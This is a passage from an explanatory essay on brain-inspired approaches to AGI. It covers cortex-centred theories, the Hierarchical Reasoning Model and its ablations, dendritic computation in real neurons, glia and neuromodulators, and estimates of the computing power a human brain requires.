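Suppose a child notices a biscuit. The cortex comes up with a thought, "take it". Other learned circuits predict how the steering subsystem will react, perhaps to a sweet taste and then to an angry parent. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with what it senses directly, such as low blood sugar. It then either endorses the thought, and the child reaches out, or rejects it, and the cortex tries another. The actual taste and scolding then correct the predictions for next time.

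Engineers who wanted AGI would need to reproduce the learning subsystem's algorithms, but they could leave out most of the steering subsystem, since a computer doesn't need instincts for things like breathing. They would still need some of it, because the machine needs a way to judge which thoughts are worth pursuing. Byrnes worries that engineers might understand how to make such a machine capable well before they know how to give it decent motives.

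Many neuroscientists would object to so much emphasis on the cortex. Rats that have their cortex removed soon after birth still grow up able to walk, eat, play and mate. In *How deep is the brain? The shallow brain hypothesis* (2023), Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru argue that theorists have concentrated on how signals pass up and down a hierarchy of cortical areas, and neglected the direct connections between areas at every level and structures beneath the cortex. Those structures may do much of the brain's cognitive processing in parallel.

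The objection is a serious problem for Kurzweil and Hawkins, whose theories are almost entirely about neocortex. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, who already counts the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia as learners. But the brain's learning systems don't all work in the same way. *Position* (Park, 2026) contrasts the hippocampus with the basal ganglia. The hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. It activates only a few neurons for each memory, which keeps similar memories distinct, and a recurrent circuit can later rebuild the whole pattern from a fragment, so that the word "summer" brings back sand and the sound of waves. The basal ganglia learn habits slowly, strengthening or weakening connections according to whether a reward was better or worse than expected.

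Park thinks language models resemble the habit system and will need something like a hippocampus to become AGI. The analogy is rough, since a language model can also use a fact it has read once in its instructions, but the biology does suggest that the brain has several learning algorithms, which might still be few enough to find. Byrnes's model would be less plausible if the steering subsystem or the innate layout of the cortex turned out to contribute a large share of intelligence, because both contain genetically specified details that engineers can't get by training.

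### Learning from animals

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argue in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that innate structure does contribute a great deal. The paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, has 27 authors, including Hawkins, Sejnowski and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They write that, thanks to evolution, animals are born with most of the skills they need or pick them up quickly. Byrnes could reply that a newborn foal stands up using its brainstem, so the two views conflict only if the innate skills are in the cortex.

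Zador and colleagues want far more "NeuroAI", their name for research that looks to brains for the ingredients of intelligence. They propose an embodied Turing test, which a robotic or simulated animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, guided by existing recordings of each animal's brain and behaviour.

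Zador and colleagues base this order on evolution. Animals have been moving through an unpredictable world for more than 500 million years, whereas abstract thought, in a line they quote from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is a new trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old. They infer that matching animals is most of the work and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They also point out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That is nearly 300 times the energy a brain uses in its first twenty years, though the comparison leaves out the energy used over the course of the brain's evolution.

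AI hasn't developed in the order they recommended since 2022. Language models became much better at mathematics and programming without first learning to build a nest or climb a tree. This shows that a machine can gain a great deal of abstract ability without a foundation of animal skills, though it doesn't refute the claim that general intelligence needs one.

Their historical case is also disputed. Zador and colleagues say neuroscience has been a critical driver of AI. They cite image-recognition systems called convolutional networks, which drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, and reinforcement learning, which drew on animal behaviour. They admit that the influential findings are often decades old and that the two fields exchange ideas less than they used to. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence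 from studying the brain?* (2024), concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. For example, computer scientists had already built a reinforcement learning algorithm around the gap between expected and actual reward when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it in 1997 to explain the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys.

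Gershman's reading fits the record better, at least for language models, whose central design came from research on machine translation. Whichever side is right, the history is also relevant to brain-like AGI because the borrowed ideas were simple, engineers had to change them a good deal, and decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries and their wide use in AI.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

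The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in June 2025 by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, offers a rare chance to check how much an idea borrowed from the brain contributes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, say its design follows the brain, where higher areas work slowly and abstractly while lower areas handle fast detail. It has only 27 million weights, far fewer than a large language model has. They reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, against 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. Large models have since improved a great deal. According to Fortune (2025), the company's founders believe HRM can surpass transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, though both of HRM's own modules consist of transformer blocks.

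HRM keeps two internal states, a slow one $z_H$ and a fast one $z_L$, and updates them from the puzzle $x$ like this:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \quad \text{at every step}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \quad \text{once every } T \text{ steps}$$

After a few such cycles the model produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds the states back in up to 16 times, and each time the model tries to improve the answer. During training it gets a correction after each attempt.

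ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which it didn't consider meaningful progress. The foundation's researchers then changed one component at a time, using the public puzzles, where they report that HRM scored 41%.

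| Change to the system | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training only on example pairs from the test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

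The two-speed hierarchy that made HRM sound like a brain added little to its performance. Its small advantage over the transformer may partly come from extra computation, because HRM does more work per pass. ARC Prize also found that HRM identifies each puzzle by a code it must have seen in training. This version therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without retraining, which leaves it far from general intelligence.

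Wang and colleagues could fairly call the outer loop brain-inspired too, since they list feedback among the brain's principles. But AI researchers had already used a similar loop in an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, and the idea of checking an answer twice doesn't require neuroscience.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and stripped the biology out. Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network that alternately updates its working notes and its current answer. With 7 million weights it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 training examples, it solved 87%, against 55% for HRM. (Wang and colleagues' abstract claims nearly perfect Sudoku results from 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect results in their paper come from a training set of 3.8 million.)

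Much of that gain came from dropping a shortcut in HRM, which learns only from the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues had defended this partly on the grounds that brains probably can't replay their whole history of activity to assign credit. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the shortcut into her model, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Her model's results also need some discounting. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of its ARC score comes from solving many altered copies of a puzzle and taking a majority vote.

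HRM's internal activity seemed to offer separate evidence that it resembles a brain. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each state varies in, using the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, and if one has nine times the variance of the other the ratio drops to about 1.2. After training on Sudoku, the slow state scored 89.95 and the fast one 30.22, so the slow state's ratio was about 3 times as large. The corresponding figure for higher and lower areas of mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such gap, which suggests that the difference came from learning. Still, one roughly similar number is slight evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Feather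 and colleagues would want the model's activity to match a brain's as closely as one brain matches another.

The division of labour between the slow and fast states also changes with the puzzle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) interfered with each state while HRM was running. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state held most of the unfinished route. Swapping in the fast state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onward, while swapping the slow state did little until the end. If the slow state made plans and the fast state carried them out, those roles should stay the same across puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang also tested recurrent transformers with a single state, and one slightly outperformed HRM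 at Sudoku.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) has since launched HRM-Text, a language model with a billion weights, which it again describes as brain-inspired. The company claims that the model needs up to 1,000 times less training text than leading models. That would be a valuable result if independent tests confirmed it, but researchers would also have to test the model's components separately before anyone could attribute the result to its brain-inspired design.

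### Training on brain recordings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving existing models data from brains instead of searching for principles. Donoso, who works at a Swiss neurotechnology company, starts from the idea that everything people write or say is a narrow product of their brain activity. Brain scans might therefore contain information about how people think that their words leave out. Because scans are expensive, he would save them for a few important stages of training. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", neural signals would help indicate which of a model's answers are good, as people's ratings do now. In "chain of thought from human brain", brain recordings of people working through problems would guide the model's own reasoning.

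The paper is theoretical and does not test either method on a large general model. Donoso cites earlier work in which brain data improved smaller systems for tasks such as recognising images. The main difficulty is data quality. Functional MRI, the most common way of imaging activity throughout the brain, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds, so scans may miss the same details of thought that written text leaves out.

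Even if training a transformer to predict brain scans succeeded, it wouldn't produce brain-like AGI in the strict sense, because the model would still be a transformer and might predict the scans by methods no brain uses. Donoso presents this approach as a middle ground between enlarging current models and designing new ones from neuroscience.

### Whether emulation research would get there first

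Byrnes, like Bostrom, expects that people trying to emulate a brain would be able to build brain-like AGI before they finished the emulation. The argument is that both projects need the brain's learning rules, but only emulation needs a map of a human brain. A brain-like AGI would form its connections through training, so its builders could study the rules in mice long before anyone could afford to scan a human brain.

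A working mouse emulation would make the search much easier. Experimenters could delete a cell type, simplify a synapse or replace a patch of cortex with a few lines of code, then run the emulation again to see whether the mouse could still learn a maze. They could do this thousands of times without surgery. Whatever remained after the simplifying would be a good candidate for the brain's algorithm, and a company with plenty of computing power could immediately try it at a larger scale.

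The weak step is going from local rules to an algorithm. A team that copied the rules without understanding what they achieve together might be able to build only a copy. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, but no general learning method has come out of it. Convolutional networks, by contrast, came from recordings of cat neurons, without any map of a cat's brain. Brain-like AGI would probably come before full emulation if the brain has a few principles that still work when simplified. If the emulated mouse stopped learning whenever anyone simplified it, there would be no such principles to find, and full emulation would have to come first.

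## What real neurons do that the models leave out

The most common criticism of attempts to mimic the brain is that their model neurons are too simple. The artificial neuron is the easiest to criticize, because its output depends only on its present inputs. Stone (2024) points out in *AI versus the human brain* that a biological neuron's voltage and firing rate both depend on the inputs it received in the recent past.

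A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a short memory, but a synapse has the same effect wherever it sits on the cell, and more excitation never makes the neuron fire less. In the usual networks of such neurons, the cells affect one another only through spikes arriving at synapses, and each cell's own properties stay fixed. None of these four simplifications is true of real neurons. It is hard to say whether a machine has to do without them too in order to be intelligent.

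### Branches that compute

A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, has thousands of synapses, most of them on its branching dendrites. Those branches contain ion channels that open and close in response to voltage, so a branch can amplify its inputs or produce its own spike.

Much of this depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many excitatory synapses. At resting voltage, magnesium blocks the channel even when the synapse is active, and a rise in voltage drives the magnesium out. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, model the unblocked fraction at a voltage of $V$ millivolts as

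$$G = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.077V}/3.57}$$

The value of $G$ is about 1% at −75 millivolts and about 14% at −40, so the same synapse conducts about 13 times as well if its neighbours have already raised the voltage of that stretch of dendrite.

A neuron like this resembles a small network. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output takes an artificial network with at least two layers. Such a network has the form

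$$y = g\left(\sum_j a_j\, s\left(\sum_i w_{ij} x_i\right)\right)$$

The inner sum adds up the synapses on branch $j$, $s$ is the branch's response, $a_j$ is the branch's influence on the cell body, and $g$ is the cell body's response. Suppose a branch responds only when at least three of its synapses are active. Three active synapses on one branch will affect the cell body, while three on separate branches will not, but a point neuron would respond the same way in both cases.

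Researchers often test the power of a single neuron with exclusive-or (XOR), a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single artificial neuron with a threshold can't compute it. Suppose the inputs have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the neuron fires when its total input exceeds $\theta$. It must not fire when there is no input, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must both exceed $\theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2$ also exceeds $\theta$, and the neuron wrongly fires for both inputs together. A single unit can compute XOR only if its response falls again when the input becomes too strong.

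Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues found a response of this kind in human dendrites (*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, 2020). They used slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its main dendrite, often about 300 micrometres away, and injected current. The dendrite produced spikes that depended on calcium channels, whereas ordinary spikes depend on sodium channels.

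An ordinary spike has nearly the same height however strong the stimulus is. These dendritic spikes were tallest when the current only just reached the threshold $I_{\text{th}}$, and they shrank as it rose further. Across 12 dendrites, Gidon and colleagues fitted an exponential decline, which makes the height relative to its maximum about

$$h = e^{-(I/I_{\text{th}} - 1)/0.39} \qquad \text{for } I \ge I_{\text{th}}$$

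To see how this produces XOR, suppose two groups of synapses, X and Y, each deliver 1.1 times the threshold current, and their currents add.

| X | Y | Input, in thresholds | Height of the dendritic spike | Dendrite's answer (XOR) | Cell body's answer (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 77% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 77% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 5% | 0 | 1 |

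In Gidon and colleagues' own scheme, the dendrite computes XOR, but the cell body fires for either input or both. People who say that a human neuron computes XOR usually leave this out. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR only in a simulated dendrite, using two groups of 25 synapses. In living cells, they injected current through an electrode instead of activating two separate groups of synapses.

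In some of the living neurons, the whole cell responded most strongly to intermediate input. In one, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents didn't. Gidon and colleagues could test for this effect in 12 cells, and in 4 of them stronger dendritic current reduced the cell body's firing.

Li and colleagues simulated human neurons with three different shapes to see whether an XOR response could reach the cell body. When each synapse received its own irregular train of spikes, either group of synapses alone made the cell fire, but both together held its voltage too high for it to produce spikes. This happened in at least 18 of 20 runs under each condition they repeated with new random inputs. The XOR response failed completely when all the synapses fired at the same instant. The simulations borrowed their calcium mechanism from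 Gidon and colleagues' model, so they don't independently confirm that mechanism, and the full effect still needs testing in living cells.

In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) called the recordings ground-breaking but gave several reasons for caution. Human tissue is scarce, and patients differ in age, disease and medication. Gidon and colleagues found human dendrites more excitable than a rat's, but another group had found the opposite in a deeper layer of cortex. Nobody knew how an intact human brain uses these spikes. Three artificial neurons can also compute XOR, so the recordings are better evidence that one neuron can replace several simple units than that it can do something a network of them can't.

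### How many artificial neurons make a real one?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one. They used an existing computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and a dozen types of ion channel. They fed the model random patterns of synaptic input and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

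As a check, they applied the same method to an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit copied it very well. The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and applied the same filters at every moment in time. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it would score the one with the spike higher about 99% of the time.

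Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving a simpler type of excitatory receptor. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could now predict the cell's behavior equally well. Much of the neuron's complexity therefore seems to come from one type of receptor, whose effect depends on the activity of nearby synapses.

The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the research centre where the three work, puts the total at 600 to 900 point neurons, which matches five to seven layers of 128. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* claims that the complexity of the whole brain "explodes exponentially" as a result.

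Replacing every neuron with 900 units would turn the brain's 86 billion neurons into about 77 trillion units. This is probably too many, because about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few short dendrites.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, since training might have missed a smaller network that works. Later research suggests that it did. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that in the original study a four-layer network fit nearly as well as the seven-layer one, which had 9.2 million adjustable parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with slowly fading internal memories and a nonlinear way of combining its synaptic inputs. The model matched the spikes of a detailed layer 5 cell with only a few thousand parameters. The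 earlier network apparently needed most of its size because its architecture was poorly suited to neurons.

The experiment may underestimate a living neuron in other respects. The network copied a computer model, so it couldn't show any behaviour the model lacked. The model was also of a rat neuron, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that human neurons are harder for deep networks to copy. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons*, published in 2026, describes many narrow points along the dendrites of human cortical neurons and proposes that they divide each branch into small compartments that can respond separately. If so, copying a human neuron may take more units than copying a rat neuron, though probably not a completely different kind of model.

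### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons also communicate in ways that don't appear in a map of their synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine spread through the tissue. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, can act similarly, often for longer.

A slight chemical change in a neuron can have a large effect. In the integrate-and-fire example near the start, a weak current raised a neuron's voltage to −52 millivolts, just short of the −50 it needed to fire. If a neuromodulator lowers the threshold to −53, the same current makes the neuron fire about 35 times a second, with no change in the wiring.

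In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons controls part of the stomach. Eve Marder and others found that different chemicals called neuromodulators make the circuit produce different rhythms, and that some neurons can leave one rhythm and join another. The wiring allows a set of possible behaviours and the neuromodulators help select one, so a wiring diagram isn't enough to predict what the circuit will do.

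Gap junctions are pores that connect two neurons directly. Current flows through them in proportion to the voltage difference, so the current into a cell is

$$I_{\text{gap}} = g_{\text{gap}}\,(V_{\text{neighbour}} - V)$$

Gap junctions usually carry signals in both directions, with almost no delay and without a spike. In the mammalian cortex, they mostly link inhibitory neurons and help them fire together. A modeller can include one by adding a single term to the integrate-and-fire equation. Finding them in real brain tissue is harder, because the electron microscope images used for large wiring maps often don't show them clearly.

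The human brain also contains roughly as many glia as neurons. Glia don't fire ordinary spikes, and neuroscientists long thought they mainly supported neurons. *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* (Khakh, 2025) says that after a slow start, researchers now recognise that astrocytes, a common type of glia, affect neural circuits and behaviour.

When a young zebrafish keeps trying to swim but gets nowhere, it first becomes more active and then gives up for a while. Norepinephrine drives both responses. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, published in 2025, traces how it makes the fish give up. Norepinephrine causes glia to release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells. The adenosine then acts on receptors on neurons in the hindbrain, and the fish stops struggling. A model containing only neurons and their synapses could not reproduce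 this route, however accurate its wiring.

Mammals have similar chemistry. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes norepinephrine suppressing synapses in the hippocampus through astrocytes that release ATP and adenosine. Astrocyte activity there also carries information about an animal's location, according to *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer’s disease*. The location finding is weaker evidence of a computational role than the zebrafish work, because a cell's activity can reflect an animal's position without the brain using that information.

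A zebrafish model might need only one extra variable, which builds up when swimming fails and then inhibits the right neurons. But somebody first has to discover that the variable exists, what raises it and which cells it affects.

### Learning and memory

Engineers usually train an artificial network with a single procedure, but a real synapse changes in several ways at once, over periods from milliseconds to years.

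A synapse's strength can change within a single burst of spikes, so describing it as one number is misleading. Some synapses weaken during a burst because they run low on neurotransmitter. If each spike uses up 40% of the remaining supply and there is no time to recover, the second spike has 60% of the original effect and the third has 36%. Other synapses grow stronger during a burst. *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* compares this short-term plasticity to a filter that passes some frequencies of incoming spikes better than others. Synapses also strengthen and weaken over longer periods, which is important for learning. Neurons can grow and remove synapses, and they can strengthen or weaken all their synapses together to keep their activity within a workable range.

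Some learning depends on dendrites. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues studied hippocampal neurons that fire when a mouse is in a particular place. They found that a single long-lasting voltage surge in the dendrites could give a neuron a new preferred place by strengthening synapses that were active seconds before or after the surge. The classic rules for strengthening synapses require spikes within tens of milliseconds of each other and usually many repetitions. A point neuron with only those rules would not reproduce this form of one-shot learning.

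Dendrites might also help determine which synapses change. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error. Researchers generally consider it implausible that the brain uses this algorithm, because a synapse doesn't seem to have access to the necessary information. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Petrovici, 2026) reviews models that address this problem by giving neurons separate compartments. A neuron can then carry several pieces of information at once, so its synapses can calculate an error signal locally. In the models, this lets networks learn much more complex tasks than they could by strengthening connections between cells that fire together.

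The models show only that cortex could learn this way. If they are right, they strengthen the case for simplified neurons, because the elaborate dendrites would be the brain's way of adjusting synapses to reduce error, which ordinary computers already do without dendrites.

Some researchers think cells also store memories internally. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported in 2014 that individual Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, can learn a time interval. In ferrets, they stimulated one set of a cell's input fibres and then, after a fixed interval, another set. After training, stimulating the first set alone made the cell pause its firing at about the right moment, for intervals of up to 300 milliseconds. Because the researchers stimulated the fibres directly, other neurons were unlikely to be supplying the timing, so they concluded that the timing mechanism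 is inside the cell.

In 2018 David Glanzman's group extracted RNA, a molecule that cells use to carry and regulate genetic instructions, from sea slugs that had received electric shocks. When the group injected it into other slugs, they kept up a defensive reflex for longer after a touch, as the shocked slugs did. This might mean that RNA stores part of the memory. But a general increase in sensitivity is a very simple kind of memory, and the RNA could have made neurons more excitable without carrying specific information. Most neuroscientists still think that synapses hold most of what animals learn.

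If cells do store memories internally, an emulation built from a map of synapses would lose them. The loss would matter less for AGI, since a generic emulation could learn new things, but it would still need whatever mechanism the cells use to store memories.

### Whether a machine would need all this

Complicated machinery can carry out a simple function. Many of a neuron's molecules keep it alive, repair it or supply it with energy, and there was no evolutionary pressure to keep the rest simple. The model neuron with a few thousand parameters supports this, because it replaced a simulation that has to solve thousands of equations. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) reports a similar result. A single-compartment model couldn't reproduce the voltage at the cell body of a detailed model neuron, but it came close when a small neural network supplied the missing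 current from the dendrites.

This is the most useful reply for whole brain emulation, which needs details to stop mattering below some level. It also helps brain-like AGI, since simple functions are easier to discover. But the evidence covers only how a neuron turns inputs into spikes over short periods. Nobody has shown that a few thousand parameters are enough to capture how a neuron changes over weeks of learning.

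A machine may also have the brain's abilities without its biology. Stone observes that AI engineers mostly care whether a system solves a problem, not whether it thinks like a human. The language models of 2026 perform many intellectual tasks at a high level using artificial neurons that have no dendrites, glia or neuromodulators.

This argument supports brain-like AGI, whose builders can replace a chemical system with a line of code that has the same effect. It doesn't help emulation, which has to reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behaviour. It also gives only limited support to copying the brain as a fallback. If every other approach had failed, one plausible explanation would be that simple units lack something important, and engineers could no longer cite the success of ordinary AI as evidence that the biology is unnecessary.

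The complexity of real neurons is less of a problem for emulation, because enough simple units can approximate a complicated one. Beniaguev and colleagues' network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it copied. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a similar method that reproduces the effects of NMDA receptors, including a neuron's ability to detect inputs that arrive close together. So if a detailed model of a neuron is accurate, its complexity is mainly a problem of computing power.

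Most of the difficulty is in measuring the neuron, which someone has to do before a network can copy it. Learning adds another complication. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the first layer of their network corresponds to synapses that can change with experience, while the deeper layers represent fixed properties of the cell. A brain made of such neurons therefore differs from an ordinary network with more layers, and an emulation that adjusted every weight would learn in a way the brain can't.

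Complex units may still be worth having even when simple ones can replace them. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks in which they could adjust the complexity of each unit. They divided a fixed budget of $P$ parameters among $N$ neurons:

$$P = N(k_e + k_c)$$

Here $k_e$ is the number of parameters each neuron uses for its internal processing and $k_c$ is the number it uses for its connections. If the total number of parameters is fixed, making each neuron more complex means having fewer neurons.

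Spieler and colleagues tested the networks on adding pairs of spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. In both tasks, networks of intermediate neurons did better than networks with many very simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When they quadrupled the budget on the text task, the best choice went from 512 neurons with 15 internal memory units each to 1,024 with 25 each. Their explanation is that very simple neurons give noisy answers, while adding neurons eventually produces a lot of repetition.

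This suggests that the brain's complicated neurons are an efficient use of limited resources, and that AI designers may have been wrong to assume that the simplest unit is best. Adding more neurons kept improving performance in these experiments when the budget was allowed to grow, so the results don't show that simple units reach a limit.

### An experiment that could settle it

Zanichelli and colleagues, who call the choice of essential details "a strictly empirical question", list gap junctions, glia, neuromodulators and specific proteins among the features whose importance remains poorly understood. They recommend starting with as much detail as possible in small animals, namely *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and finding out what a model can do without. (Attempts to run the worm's nervous system are a story of their own.)

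In a larval zebrafish, the experiment could extend the Harvard, Google and Janelia project, which recorded a fish's brain activity and then scanned the same brain. Researchers would also record the fish while it learned and gave up, and while they switched selected neurons on and off with light. Zanichelli and colleagues note that switching neurons matters because several different sets of model parameters often fit the same passive recordings. When they scanned the brain, the researchers would label as many of the relevant molecules as possible. They would then build the most detailed model they could and test it on recordings they hadn't used to build it.

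If that model worked, they would simplify it one feature at a time, for example by replacing the branching neurons with point neurons, deleting the gap junctions or holding the neuromodulators constant. After each change they would have to refit the remaining parameters, since a simpler model might then do just as well. A feature would count as unnecessary if the model without it still matched the fish about as closely as one fish matches another. That test would need to cover behaviour in a simulated body and learning over hours or days, as well as brain activity over the next few seconds.

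Researchers could test the model's predictions in living fish. If it predicts that a fish without the signal from its glia will keep struggling, they can block the adenosine receptors and see whether the fish does. A model that fitted the original recordings for the wrong reasons would probably fail some of these tests.

Nobody can yet do the whole experiment. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even a clear result in a fish would leave some doubt about people, whose cortical neurons are larger and may have dendritic spikes that other species lack. Researchers would have to repeat at least part of the test on mammalian cortex, perhaps on a small piece of mouse brain and then on slices of human tissue. But if point neurons with a few added chemical variables could reproduce a fish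 that learns, it would be much harder to argue that such models are hopelessly simple. If even the most detailed model failed, researchers trying to emulate brains would know they were missing something before anyone spent billions of dollars scanning a human one.

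## How much computing a brain would need

The more biological detail a brain model has to include, the more computing power it needs. The usual measure is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation (a FLOP) is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Published estimates for the human brain run from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{43}$ FLOP/s.

Uncertainty about the brain explains only part of that gap. Some estimates are for a program that can do what the brain does by any method, while others are for a model that imitates the brain's parts, from large groups of neurons down to single molecules.

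### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec took the first approach. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

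$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only 1,000 times its neurons, so scaling by neurons would give $10^{12}$. An earlier version of his estimate, which did scale by neuron count, came to $10^{13}$, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

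It is also unclear whether a program that finds edges does everything a retina does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports that deep networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells need at least $10^7$ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million cells that send signals out of the retina would need $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain as Moravec did would then give $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence. A network trained to predict a cell may be much larger than it needs to be to do what the cell does.

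Moravec says his total is probably too small to simulate actual neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, and he meant it for efficient programs that imitate what thousands of neurons do together. It is therefore an estimate for brain-like AGI at most, not for emulation.

### Counting what happens at the synapses

The commonest method is to count the brain's synapses, multiply by how often each one acts, and multiply again by the number of calculations each action takes. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 version assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. He lets every connection act once every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second:

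$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

He rounds this to $10^{16}$ a second. He also gives an upper figure of $10^{19}$, which assumes 1,000 calculations for each event to allow for dendrites that combine their inputs in complicated ways. In his 2012 book he arrives at only $10^{14}$, because he counts pattern recognisers instead of individual synapses, with 300 million recognisers each needing about 300,000 calculations a second.

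The least reliable number in the 2005 calculation is the 200. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts, but on average they fire far less often. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the brain's energy consumption to calculate that cortical neurons average about 0.16 spikes a second. He found that 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings can suggest higher rates because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

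Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second. He was looking for an amount of computing sufficient to perform the brain's tasks, which may be well above the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might use fewer.

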